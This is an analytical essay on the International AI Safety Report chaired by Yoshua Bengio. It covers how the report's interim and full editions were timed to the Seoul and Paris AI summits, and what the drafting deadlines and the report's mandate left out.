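# The International AI Safety Report and the Seoul and Paris Summit Deadlines

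## What the report is and how it was tied to the summits

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It covers what such AI can do, its risks, and technical methods for reducing them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first round of work produced an interim report, published on 17 May 2024, and a full report, published on 29 January 2025. Each came out less than two weeks before an international AI summit, the first in Seoul and the second in Paris.

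### What the Bletchley countries asked for

The report also began at a summit, the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for ministers, company executives and researchers. The governments there signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable systems of the day. On 2 November, the summit's second day, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report to help build that understanding, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it.

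The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of about a page, sets out the terms. Bengio's team would summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without producing new material, and would publish "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit". They would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, although the government hoped the result would inform policy at home and abroad. The government also wanted the work to complement efforts at the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and to feed into the UN's advisory body on AI.

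The ban on recommendations probably made such broad government support possible. The supporters included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the European Union. They would probably not all have backed a document with advice on how to regulate, but backing a summary of the evidence committed them to much less.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had promised a new AI safety summit every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). These regular meetings gave the report a deadline and an audience of ministers.

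### What counts as general-purpose AI

The commission used the term "frontier AI" and the rules that followed used "advanced AI", neither of which is precise. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), gave a working definition that separated models from systems. A model is the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4, and a system is the product built around one or more models, such as the ChatGPT app.

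A model is general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model or on a specialised model derived from one, so a medical chatbot fine-tuned from a general language model qualifies. A model does not have to handle several media, such as text and images, or cover several subjects. One that performs many different tasks within structural biology also counts.

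The report does not cover narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, or lethal autonomous weapons, which Bengio and the writers left to other forums. They also warned against confusing general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match or beat humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI doesn't have to be nearly that capable, and it already exists.

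The interim report concentrated on systems at least as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, the leading models of spring 2024. The full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), focused on the most advanced systems at the time of writing and on future ones that might be more capable. Because the most advanced systems change with every major release, the cutoff date for evidence matters more here than in most scientific reviews.

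### Who could overrule whom

On 1 February 2024, three months after the report was commissioned, the UK government published the principles and procedures for it in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They gave nearly all the formal power to the chair, Bengio, who had ultimate responsibility for the report and the final decision on its scope, writers and wording.

Bengio, advised by the secretariat, appointed the writing group that drafted the text. Sixteen people wrote the interim report and twenty-nine the full one, counting the lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank. Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, was scientific lead on both, a post that is not in the rules. Bengio also chose the senior advisers, who were to guide and support the writers. They included Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI,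 and Arvind Narayanan, who has long been sceptical of such forecasts.

Governments took part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the Bletchley summit could nominate one member, as could the European Union and the United Nations, which made 32. The OECD added a nominee in time for the full report. Some members were academics and others were serving officials. The American member, for example, worked at the Department of Commerce and the EU's at the European Commission. The panel, chaired by Bengio, had to comment on drafts and meet at least twice during the writing of each report. Its members also agreed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. The rules called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit.

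The secretariat ran the process. Most of its staff worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and a few worked at Mila. They convened the panel, collected its comments, coordinated the edits and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The rules also made them responsible for delivering the report on time. They had no vote on the content, though whoever collates the comments on a large document has some influence over it.

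When panel members disagreed with each other or with the draft, Bengio and the secretariat first had to look for consensus. If they failed, Bengio decided. The panel then saw a near-final version, and any member who still objected could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The panel had no veto or right of appeal.

One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, used that right in the interim report. He recorded his concern that the tone was "excessively negative" and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked that future editions cover the effects of generative AI on education, information and democratic processes, the role of human rights assessments, and the range of regulatory approaches to societal risks. The last request tested the limits of the report's mandate to stay neutral on policy. Bengio printed both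 notes at the back, and the text stayed the same. It is unclear why the other 31 members recorded no objections. They may have agreed with the draft, won their changes earlier, or decided that a note at the back was not worth the trouble.

The official descriptions of this arrangement slightly overstate the experts' independence. In both editions the contributors state that the independent experts, led by the chair, collectively had full discretion over the content, but the rules let the chair overrule the other experts. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the full report, goes further and denies any government influence over the content. Yet in the interim report Bengio thanked the government-nominated panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for its comments on the full draft. Governments therefore had some influence over the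 content but did not control it. The British government housed the secretariat and owned the copyright in both editions, but nothing in the rules allowed it to change the text.

### How one report became two

On 1 November 2023, the day before the report was commissioned, the British technology minister Michelle Donelan announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France would host another in a year. *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), a Reuters article in The Korea Times, reported the announcement. The deadline of "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit" therefore meant by about May 2024. The statement of 2 November mentioned only one report.

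The principles and procedures of February 2024 provided for a first report "in two iterations", one in the second quarter of 2024 and another, building on it, in the fourth. This schedule did not mention the summits. A UK government press release issued the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, linked the two, promising initial findings before the Korean summit in the spring and a second publication to coincide with the talks in France. In the release, Bengio called the report a tool for informing discussions at both summits "later this year".

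The government did not explain the split in either document. One likely reason is that the next summit was to be a limited one. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described it as a "mini virtual summit", held by teleconference as an interim review of progress since Bletchley. An interim report suited that meeting, and the complete version could wait for the next full gathering in person. The other likely reason is that Bengio had only about six months to recruit writers and advisers, have governments nominate a panel, and get the panel's comments on drafts. Publishing in two stages let him meet the exact terms of the original promise and still have most of a year for the complete review.

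Even the first stage was tight, with only 106 days between the publication of the rules and the interim report. In that time, the panel also had to meet and read a near-final draft.

| Date | Event | Days until the next summit opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Commission at Bletchley Park | 201 |
| 1 February 2024 | Panel announced; principles and procedures published | 110 |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | 4 |
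| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | – |
| 5 December 2024 | Writing cut-off for the full report | 67 |
| 29 January 2025 | Full report | 12 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | – |

Later accounts sometimes understate these gaps. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the full report came out "just one week ahead" of the Paris summit. The gap was twelve days, which is still not long for a minister's staff to absorb more than 200 pages of main text.

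### Why the second publication moved to January

Under the rules of February 2024, the second publication was due by the end of December. It came out four weeks late, but still in time for the Paris summit, because the summit had also been moved.

In April 2024, Reuters still expected France to host the summit "later in 2024", in a story carried by ThePrint (2024). On 29 April, Reuters reported in a story carried by Daily Sabah that the French government was postponing the summit to 2025. When the interim report appeared less than three weeks later, the plan no longer specified the fourth quarter. Bengio and his co-authors promised the final version "ahead of the France AI Summit", without giving a month or quarter, and the UK government's press release used similar wording.

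It is less clear when France settled on 10 and 11 February. Access Partnership's *Key Takeaways from the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a consultancy's briefing dated 22 May 2024, gives those dates. A Reuters report on Fox News (2024) from the same day described the French summit only as "likely in 2025". Unless the consultancy edited its page later, some people around the Seoul summit knew the exact dates before the press did. The month, at least, was common knowledge by 24 July, when Pouget (2024) gave it as February 2025 without comment in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment.

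Good circumstantial evidence suggests that the report moved because the summit moved. The government had tied the second publication to the French talks from the start, and the fourth-quarter target disappeared within weeks of the news that those talks would be delayed. This is still an inference, because Bengio gave no reason for the new timing in his forewords to the two editions, and the government gave none on the full report's official page.

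Bengio and the secretariat most likely planned backwards from the Paris summit, rather than publishing later because the work needed more time. The fourth-quarter target had been dropped by mid-May, before work on the second edition could have fallen behind. The February date was public by July, more than four months before writing stopped on 5 December, so they had ample time to plan around it. The January publication date alone would also fit a team running a month behind. The report came out 55 days after writing stopped, and with the same gap, a report due on 31 December would have needed a cut-off around 6 November.

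## The main views on whether the summit dates helped the report

Few people have argued directly about the report's dates. Those who wrote about the summits tended to mention the report in passing, and those who wrote about the report were more interested in its scope and in who took part. Their remarks suggest four views on whether tying the report to the summits helped it, though parts of these views are reconstructions.

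### The summits got the report written

One view is that the summit dates helped, because there would have been no report without the summits' commission, deadline and audience of ministers. In the UK government announcement of February 2024, Donelan called the report part of "the enduring legacy" of Bletchley. Bengio expected the Bletchley countries to "all have a hand in its writing", which would have been much harder to arrange if they hadn't just met.

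Ministers made similar predictions when the full report came out. In the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025), the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, praised Bengio's team and said their findings would "inform crucial discussions" in Paris. She also wanted the work to continue in the long term. These predictions came before the summit, from people with an interest in the report's success.

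In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining why a calendar of summits might help. Their memo for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and Bengio was one of its thirty authors. They listed the report among the early achievements of the series and credited these partly to its "regular schedule". Regular meetings, they argued, create "a rhythm that keeps stakeholders accountable", because promises made at one summit come due at the next. Their example was companies that promised in Seoul to present at the Paris summit their plans for managing risk. The same reasoning applies to a report with a promised publication date, although they did not say so.

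A comparison with climate science strengthens the argument. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that partly inspired the AI report, typically takes five to seven years over an assessment. Bengio's team produced the interim report in six and a half months. The paper calls the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and "no small feat" given the time and resources. The deadline probably explains only part of the difference in speed, because governments have to approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and had no such power over Bengio's text.

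These people credited the dates with getting the report written, getting it out in time for the meetings and ensuring that ministers were waiting for it. None of them claimed that the dates made the text better.

### The dates cost content

On the other hand, writers who can't move a deadline arguably have to cover fewer topics, treat each one less thoroughly or consult fewer people. The summit calendar left little time for the interim report, so Bengio's team probably had to do some of all three.

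Nobody named here makes this argument outright. Bengio conceded in the interim report that time had been short, and Pouget and colleagues supplied most of the remaining pieces. They described four limitations of the process:

- It covered only general-purpose AI, and so left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people.
- It covered only risks, although many countries and companies care at least as much about benefits.
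- It involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, under rules that the British government had written alone.
- It relied on published sources, with no way to take in classified or company data or to hear from the public.

They called such limitations "inevitable compromises, particularly for such a new and urgent endeavor", and did not blame the summit dates. But elsewhere in the paper they observed that widening the scope or including more people makes it harder to work quickly. A report that has to be quick will therefore tend to be narrow. They did not apply this reasoning to the summit deadlines, though doing so would be a small step.

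The argument explains some of the report's limitations better than others. More time would not have brought facial recognition into the report, which was commissioned to review frontier AI, or added a survey of benefits, since the Bletchley countries had asked about risks. Nor did the deadline determine which countries were on the panel, since they were the ones invited to Bletchley. Lack of time is a much better explanation for the lack of public consultation. It may also explain why the British government wrote the rules alone, since it could hardly have negotiated them with thirty countries in three months. The dates therefore probably limited the report's consultation and depth more than its scope.

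### The trouble was the host

A third group of writers did not object to the deadlines but worried about who controlled the meeting, since when a report is timed for a summit, the host decides how much attention it gets there.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and co-author of the Carnegie paper, made the fullest case after Paris in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. In his account, governments had three aims at Bletchley: to strengthen the science of frontier risks (the purpose of the report), to give companies somewhere to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to start cooperating on risks that cross borders. Seoul made progress towards these aims. France then renamed the summit and shifted its focus to innovation and investment, and he wrote that discussion of the report was "relegated to a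 back room".

He thought it would be a mistake to ask India, the next host, to restore the old agenda. In his view, a summit that tried to address faster AI development, extreme risks, inclusion and present-day harms together would confuse issues that are better understood separately, set their supporters against one another and produce weak results on every subject. He wanted work on safety and security to continue through "their own dedicated processes", with separate channels for cooperation and close involvement of technical and security experts.

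Ó hÉigeartaigh also had a political reason. International cooperation on AI realistically needs American support, and the US vice president, JD Vance, had just attacked burdensome regulation in his Paris speech. A process limited to the most advanced models would not require broad rules across society, so Ó hÉigeartaigh expected Washington to accept it more easily. The British and American AI institutes could begin by testing models together and later bring in allies. Countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding. Cooperation might start with preventing criminals and other non-state groups from misusing powerful models, since China, the US and the UK all have much to lose from such attacks.

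Ó hÉigeartaigh did not discuss the report's schedule or say who should run it, though one can infer from his argument that it would be safer with a body whose agenda doesn't change with each host. Parts of his account also suggest that the host was not the only problem. He admitted that he and others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. He also described Paris as partly an adjustment to the American election, and another host would have had to deal with the same American delegation.

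Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet made a similar complaint in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025). They wrote that the summit "sidelined" the report's 100 scientists. They also said the scientists had agreed in Seoul to write the report, but it was commissioned at Bletchley. They proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for its public benefits. If that failed, they thought a new forum might be necessary, and they cited the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments began by sharing knowledge about civilian nuclear power and went on to discuss nuclear safety.

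The two-track idea came from the Oxford memo. Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues had warned that the series relied heavily on its hosts, and that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the first ones had. Under their plan, a core group of countries would set the agenda for the frontier track, and the host would set it for the other.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* also observed that hosts had brought in heads of state partly because each host could shape the event to its own priorities, and that fixed rules might weaken that commitment. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to keep ministers involved but remove the host's control. Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, preferred to stay with the summits despite their faults. Torchio (2025) wrote in *The Paris Summit* that "determined engagement" in them was still the best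 hope for international coordination on AI safety.

The problem continued after Paris. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series had grown and had hosts lined up through 2028, but that hosts still drove the agenda. Bengio was again a co-author, and the group again recommended two tracks.

### Paris had reasons to give the report less room

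Others thought France was right to change the summit's focus. In their view, a report confined to risks was poorly suited to a summit about jobs, investment and access to AI, and to the many countries that cared more about those subjects. They thought it reasonable for the report to have a smaller place in Paris than in Seoul.

This view, too, is partly a reconstruction. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is the most forceful defender of the change, but MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, did not mention the report. He criticized the concern about existential risk, the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. He argued that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse this fear and afraid to dismiss it, so they settled on "AI safety", a term vague enough to cover both extinction and ordinary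 security problems. He thought the fear of extinction then distracted people from "real and urgent risks", such as disinformation, new kinds of cyberattack, and amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. He approved of the Paris summit because it largely ignored the speculative risks, and he hoped governments would keep testing advanced models for the real ones. He also opposed neglecting algorithmic bias.

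MacCarthy's argument gives little support for sidelining the report. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's blog post on the interim version, lists cyber and biological misuse, disinformation, bias and loss of control among its subjects. The interim version therefore already covered most of what MacCarthy wanted governments to study. He would presumably have objected only to the material on loss of control.

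The French organisers gave different reasons. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, explained the change of name from "safety" to "action" on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which kept people from being "on the front foot". After two summits, she also wanted concrete results. Wherever she travelled, people asked how their countries could take part in AI, and she said Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia needed computing power, data and training. She asked of a summit about frontier models and red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" She still planned to keep a track on technical testing and to review the promises companies had already made.

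In public, the organisers treated the scientific work as a foundation for their own. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025) credits Bletchley with starting an effort towards "a solid scientific consensus" and presents technical solutions and common standards as the next task. Elsewhere in the kit, the organisers described a shift "from science fiction to reality", a less respectful way to refer to the same subject. In *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, published in the week of the summit, Bouverot (2025) acknowledged concerns about loss of control but did not mention the report. None of these statements is an argument that the report deserved less attention.

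The closest thing to one is an unsigned summary of the summit in the library of AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The writer found the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach to safety, which "looked to tools not rules". The contrast is odd, because Bengio's mandate kept him from recommending any rules.

The point about other countries' priorities is stronger, and people who took frontier risks seriously also accepted it. Pouget wrote in July 2024 that many countries worried most about missing out on AI's opportunities, and that France's message could appeal to them. Seoighe, the Irish panel member, had already objected to the interim report's negative tone. But Pouget also advised France to offer its own approach to the risks, and warned that going back on earlier agreements would antagonise its allies. The American forecaster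 Peter Wildeford was blunter, calling France "dangerously wrong to dismiss" the report in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*.

### Which views fit together

Several people hold more than one of these views. Bengio put his name to a memo that credits the regular summits and warns about dependence on hosts. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted the report among Bletchley's achievements but wanted a separate process for frontier safety. Both positions are consistent, since a report can be written because of one summit and neglected at a later one. One can also consistently think that the deadline got the report finished and made it thinner.

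The main disagreement is over the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh and MacCarthy agreed that it had turned away from extreme risks, and both wanted governments to keep testing advanced models for security threats. But Ó hÉigeartaigh thought losing control of AI was one of the dangers that most needed international attention, while MacCarthy thought it was a distraction, and changing the report's timetable could not settle that disagreement.

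A less prominent disagreement is over whether the deadline or the mandate caused the report's narrow scope. A later date would have produced a report better suited to Paris only if the deadline was the cause. The mandate seems the better explanation, and in that case the French would have received a longer report of the same kind. The mismatch with Paris is therefore weak evidence about whether the dates were a mistake.

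Four points remain in dispute, and better evidence could narrow each of them.

One question is what the report left out because of the deadline. The useful evidence is material that the mandate allowed but the writers omitted or treated briefly, especially where Bengio gave lack of time as the reason. Subjects outside the mandate aren't evidence against the dates.

People can also disagree about how quickly the text aged. Pouget and colleagues expected even a narrow assessment of advanced AI to struggle to stay current. Any report needs a cut-off, with or without a summit, so the relevant questions are how much the wait between the writing cut-off and the Paris summit made the report less useful to readers, and whether another timetable would have shortened it.

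Press coverage of the report at the summit is fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that a minister read the report or acted on it. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) covered Bengio presenting the report in Paris that week. The computer scientist Ali Knott noted in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the countries' final statement did not mention it. According to the writer at AI for Good, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read") for the long report.

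The last dispute is whether another schedule would work better. Ó hÉigeartaigh's separate process and the Oxford group's two tracks would both protect frontier safety from a host's change of agenda, while the Carnegie paper proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN has since set up a standing scientific panel on AI, and Bengio co-led its first, preliminary report in 2026, according to Mila. A permanent body can outlast an unsympathetic host, but it would still need a way to get ministers to read its reports, which the summits were supposed to provide.

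## What the short drafting time left out of the interim report

Bengio had 197 days between the commission at Bletchley Park and the publication of the interim report. The UK government did not announce the Expert Advisory Panel until 1 February 2024, which left 106 days for work with the panel.

Bengio admitted at the back of the interim report that he had run short of time. But some of the report's gaps came from its mandate, and others from choices he would probably have made anyway. The full report helps to distinguish these from the gaps caused by lack of time, because its writers had another 202 days before their writing cut-off.

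### Fifteen weeks of drafting

The UK government's rules required the panel of 32 nominees to comment on drafts and see a near-final version. The panel also had a say on the scope at the start, so the writers had to fit at least three exchanges with it into the fifteen weeks. If each round of comments and edits took two or three weeks, the writers had perhaps two months to produce a complete first draft. That is a guess, and some of them may have started before February, but they can't have had much longer.

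Editing of the interim report continued into the last days before publication. The report lists AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, among its examples of general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind announced the model on 8 May, nine days before the report was published. Either the panel received the near-final version extremely late or, as seems more likely, AlphaFold 3 was added to the list after the panel had seen the text.

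The interim report credits 75 experts, but most of them, 32 panel members and 26 senior advisers, advised or commented. The other 17, the scientific lead and 16 writers, were responsible for about 70 pages of main text with some 860 references. The third edition was less rushed. Its planning phase alone ran from February to July 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), nearly as long as the interim report took from commission to publication.

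Almost all the first-hand testimony about the drafting comes from Bengio. In his chair's note, he called it an "extremely rapid collaboration", and on his blog he praised the secretariat as "incredibly well organized, agile and thoughtful". A chair's praise for his own staff is weak evidence of how the work went. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, spoke to the Business Post before the report was published, for an article titled *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*. He promised a "broad" sweep of guidance for policymakers on future regulation, which sounds like more than the mandate allowed. The published introduction to the interview does not mention the timetable.

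No writer or member of the secretariat seems to have published an account of the work. The closest to one is a Carnegie paper from August 2024 on the future of such assessments. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, one of the sixteen writers, co-wrote it, and its joint lead author, Claire Dennis, shares a name with a member of the secretariat for the full report. But the paper's 24 authors did not necessarily agree with every point in it, so its criticisms can't be read as Ng's own.

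### What Bengio blamed on lack of time

In the chair's note, Bengio wrote that the short time had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, "leaving many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the next edition to cover in more detail the effect of AI on the environment and the "AI divide", the concentration of AI development in a few Western countries and China, which leaves other countries less able to benefit.

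The interim report gives the AI divide less than two pages and the environment little more than one, while loss of control and the labour market get about three each. According to the environment section, the largest training runs of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and if that figure tripled every year, a single run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours, over half of what all American data centres consumed in 2022. Water use gets only one paragraph.

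The deadline forced the writers to set priorities, and they chose to give more room to loss of control than to two subjects that matter a great deal to poorer countries. This may have been reasonable, given that the Bletchley countries had asked about frontier AI.

Bengio also wanted the evidence treated better. He expected the next edition to draw on more research, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and sum up the state of knowledge more concisely. He was satisfied with the interim report on these points "given the short time available". Lack of time is a plausible explanation, since checking a study's methods takes much longer than citing it. The treatment of evidence may also be the interim report's most serious shortcoming, because weak evidence behind a sentence is harder for readers to notice than a missing chapter.

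It is less clear whether the short drafting time explains why narrow AI was left out. The interim report's introduction attributes the exclusion to the "limited timeframe", but the same sentence gives two other reasons for concentrating on general-purpose AI, that it was advancing fastest and that its risks were less well understood. In his note at the back, Bengio said he was confident that restricting the scope had been "the right decision", and he didn't mention time as a reason. If he was right, a later deadline would presumably not have changed the scope.

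The text gives other reasons for some omissions and none for one of them:

- **Companies.** Bengio left out private-sector contributors to avoid conflicts of interest, although the writers cited research by companies.
- **Policy.** The writers did not comment on policy options, because policymakers have to choose how to balance risks and opportunities.
- **Open-source models.** They noted that scientists were still discussing the advantages and disadvantages of models that anyone can download, and said that the interim report would not discuss these in detail. They did not explain why.

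The conflict-of-interest rule did not exclude everyone from industry. Governments chose the panel members, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Lack of time may also have been a reason for the rule, though Bengio did not mention it in his note. In the same note he invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition, so he evidently thought the conflicts were manageable. But someone would have had to sift the companies' comments and decide which were self-serving, and the secretariat had little time for that in spring 2024.

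Bengio took input from only a "very limited set" of civil society organisations. Apart from the UK AI Safety Institute, the acknowledgements list four organisations, all based in Britain: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI. These were easy to reach for a secretariat housed in the British government, which is consistent with a rushed process but could also reflect habit.

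### Whether the Irish objections had to do with the deadline

Seoighe, the only panel member to record objections, had complained about the negative tone and asked for several additional subjects, including human rights assessments.

The interim report's gloomy tone had more to do with its mandate than with the short drafting time, since a review of risks mostly lists things that could go wrong. The writers tried to counter the gloom by saying several times that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. Seoighe still thought the tone could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

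The full report contains what seems to be an answer to Seoighe. Bengio and the writers added a key finding that begins "AI does not happen to us", acknowledged that uncertainty about the future "can evoke fatalism", and wrote that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. They did not credit Seoighe, and other readers may have made the same complaint. A few sentences like these don't take months to write, but revising the tone of 70 pages takes much longer than adding a note at the back, so the deadline may explain why Bengio printed the objection instead of resolving it.

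Lack of time probably wasn't the main reason the interim report left out assessments of how a system could affect people's rights, done before developers build or release it. Seoighe called their absence a "significant omission". The mandate allowed the writers to summarise research on such assessments, as long as they did not recommend them. But Bengio didn't include the subject in his list of possible improvements, and the full report has no section devoted to it, even though the writers had another 202 days. More likely, Bengio and the writers gave it a lower priority than Seoighe did. Seoighe also asked for coverage of regulatory approaches, but time had even less to do with that omission, since Bengio kept policy out of both editions.

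It is also unclear whether these views were Seoighe's own. He later described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI expertise, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), so he may have been passing on what Irish researchers had told him.

Seoighe was still on the panel for the full report, which has no appendix of differing views. The longer timetable may have allowed the panel to settle its disagreements, or Seoighe may have been satisfied or seen no point in objecting again.

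### What changed with another 202 days

The table compares the two editions on the main gaps. The gaps in the first five rows closed at least partly, and those in the last three stayed open.

| Subject | Interim report | Reason given in the interim report | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | No detailed discussion | None | Eight-page section |
| Environment | Little more than a page | Short time | Eleven pages |
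| AI divide | Less than two pages | Short time | Four pages, mainly on research and development |
| Company review | None | Conflicts of interest | 14 companies |
| Civil society review | Four British organisations | None specific to them | 19 organisations |
| Narrow AI | Outside the scope | Short time; faster progress and less-studied risks in general-purpose AI | Outside the scope |
| Benefits | No full assessment | Focus on risks | No full assessment |
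| Policy recommendations | None | Policymakers' responsibility | None |

It is hard to blame the deadline for gaps in the interim report that remained in the full report, despite the extra time. Lack of time may explain the gaps that the full report filled, but other things changed too. Thirteen writers joined the original sixteen, all of whom stayed on, and researchers published new findings during those months. People could also criticise the published interim report, and Bengio and his co-authors said that the feedback they received in Seoul and afterwards had strongly influenced the full report.

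Of the gaps in the interim report, the one on open-weight models is the most likely to have come from the short drafting time. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The mandate covered open-weight models, and the interim writers knew there was a debate to summarise. The writing group also had the expertise. It already included Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, and the full report's table of release options, from fully closed to fully open, is adapted from work he and colleagues published in 2024.

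One argument against blaming time is that, according to the full report, researchers agreed only after May 2024 that they should judge open release by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds compared with closed models or existing technology. A section in the interim report would have lacked that framework. The interim report could still have described the dispute, as it did with loss of control. It is also harder to satisfy 32 panel members on a contested subject in fifteen weeks, so the deadline probably made it tempting to leave open release out.

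The environment section grew most, from about a third as long as the section on loss of control to slightly longer than it. Some of the new material did not exist in May, such as Meta's July 2024 estimate that training its Llama 3 models caused emissions equivalent to 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the section also gained a discussion of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper to use and so encourages people to use more of it. Economists have discussed this effect since the nineteenth century, so including it did not require new research.

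New staff may explain part of the growth. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had measured the energy used to train language models by 2019, joined the writing group for the full report, so it is impossible to say how much the extra days contributed on their own. But finding the right specialist also takes time, so a shortage of specialists could itself be a result of the deadline.

The full report only partly fulfilled Bengio's promise on the AI divide. The section grew from less than two pages to four, but the main text grew from about 70 pages to about 190, so the section's share of it increased little, if at all. The section also became narrower. Bengio had wanted more on the divide that keeps people around the world from enjoying AI's benefits equally, but the full report concentrates on the "AI R&D divide", which concerns where companies and researchers develop AI.

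The section's new material is useful. The cost of training the most advanced models had been growing two- to threefold a year, and the writers found little evidence that training programmes or investment in infrastructure would narrow the gap. But much of the section repeats the interim report, including the passages on "ghost work", the low-paid labour of labelling data. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who studies AI in poorer countries, worked on both editions, so the first group did not lack expertise. The interim report was more likely limited by its scope, because writers who could not assess the benefits of AI were not well placed to describe who was missing out on them.

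### The wider review

The clearest change between the interim and full reports was in who could comment. The companies that reviewed the full report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, but OpenAI is not listed as a reviewer. The 19 civil society reviewers came from several countries. Bengio said the comments had made the report more comprehensive.

One of these reviewers, the industry and research association AI Forum New Zealand, said it was among 80 organisations invited to contribute. Because the work was confidential, it set up a sub-committee of eight people to prepare a response. The sub-committee asked for more attention to how AI's risks affect Māori and other Indigenous peoples, to data governance, and to the combination of AI with other technologies such as robotics. It isn't clear how much of this Bengio and the writers used.

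Wider consultation takes time because each organisation has to find reviewers and agree on a response, and the secretariat then has to sort the replies, potentially from dozens of organisations. Doing this in fifteen weeks, on top of the exchanges with the panel, would have been very hard. Wider consultation is therefore the strongest example of something the summit deadline kept out of the interim report, although Bengio gave a different reason for excluding companies.

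The interim report also helped the full one by giving outsiders something to respond to. Bengio could have circulated a draft without a summit, but probably to fewer people, and they would have had less reason to answer. The Seoul deadline reduced the interim report's depth, but the full report may have regained some of it through better criticism.

### What stayed out

The full report again excludes narrow AI and repeats that general-purpose AI has advanced fastest and that its risks are less well studied, but it no longer mentions limited time. This suggests that time was not the main reason for the exclusion. Even 202 days may have been too few to cover systems used in medicine, banking, advertising and many other fields, but in that case the full report could have kept limited time as a reason.

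Bengio and the writers became more explicit about benefits, which they called "vast" but "beyond this report's scope", and they pointed out that policymakers would need to consider both benefits and risks. They again made no policy recommendations and again declined to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. These limits follow from what the Bletchley countries had asked for.

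### The Carnegie criticisms

Readers can also use the full report to check the four limitations that Pouget and colleagues listed in August 2024, after a workshop that Carnegie held with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They wrote three months after the interim report and could not know what Bengio would change.

The complaints about the interim report's narrow scope and exclusive focus on risks still applied to the full report in January 2025. This supports the view that the mandate and Bengio's choices caused both.

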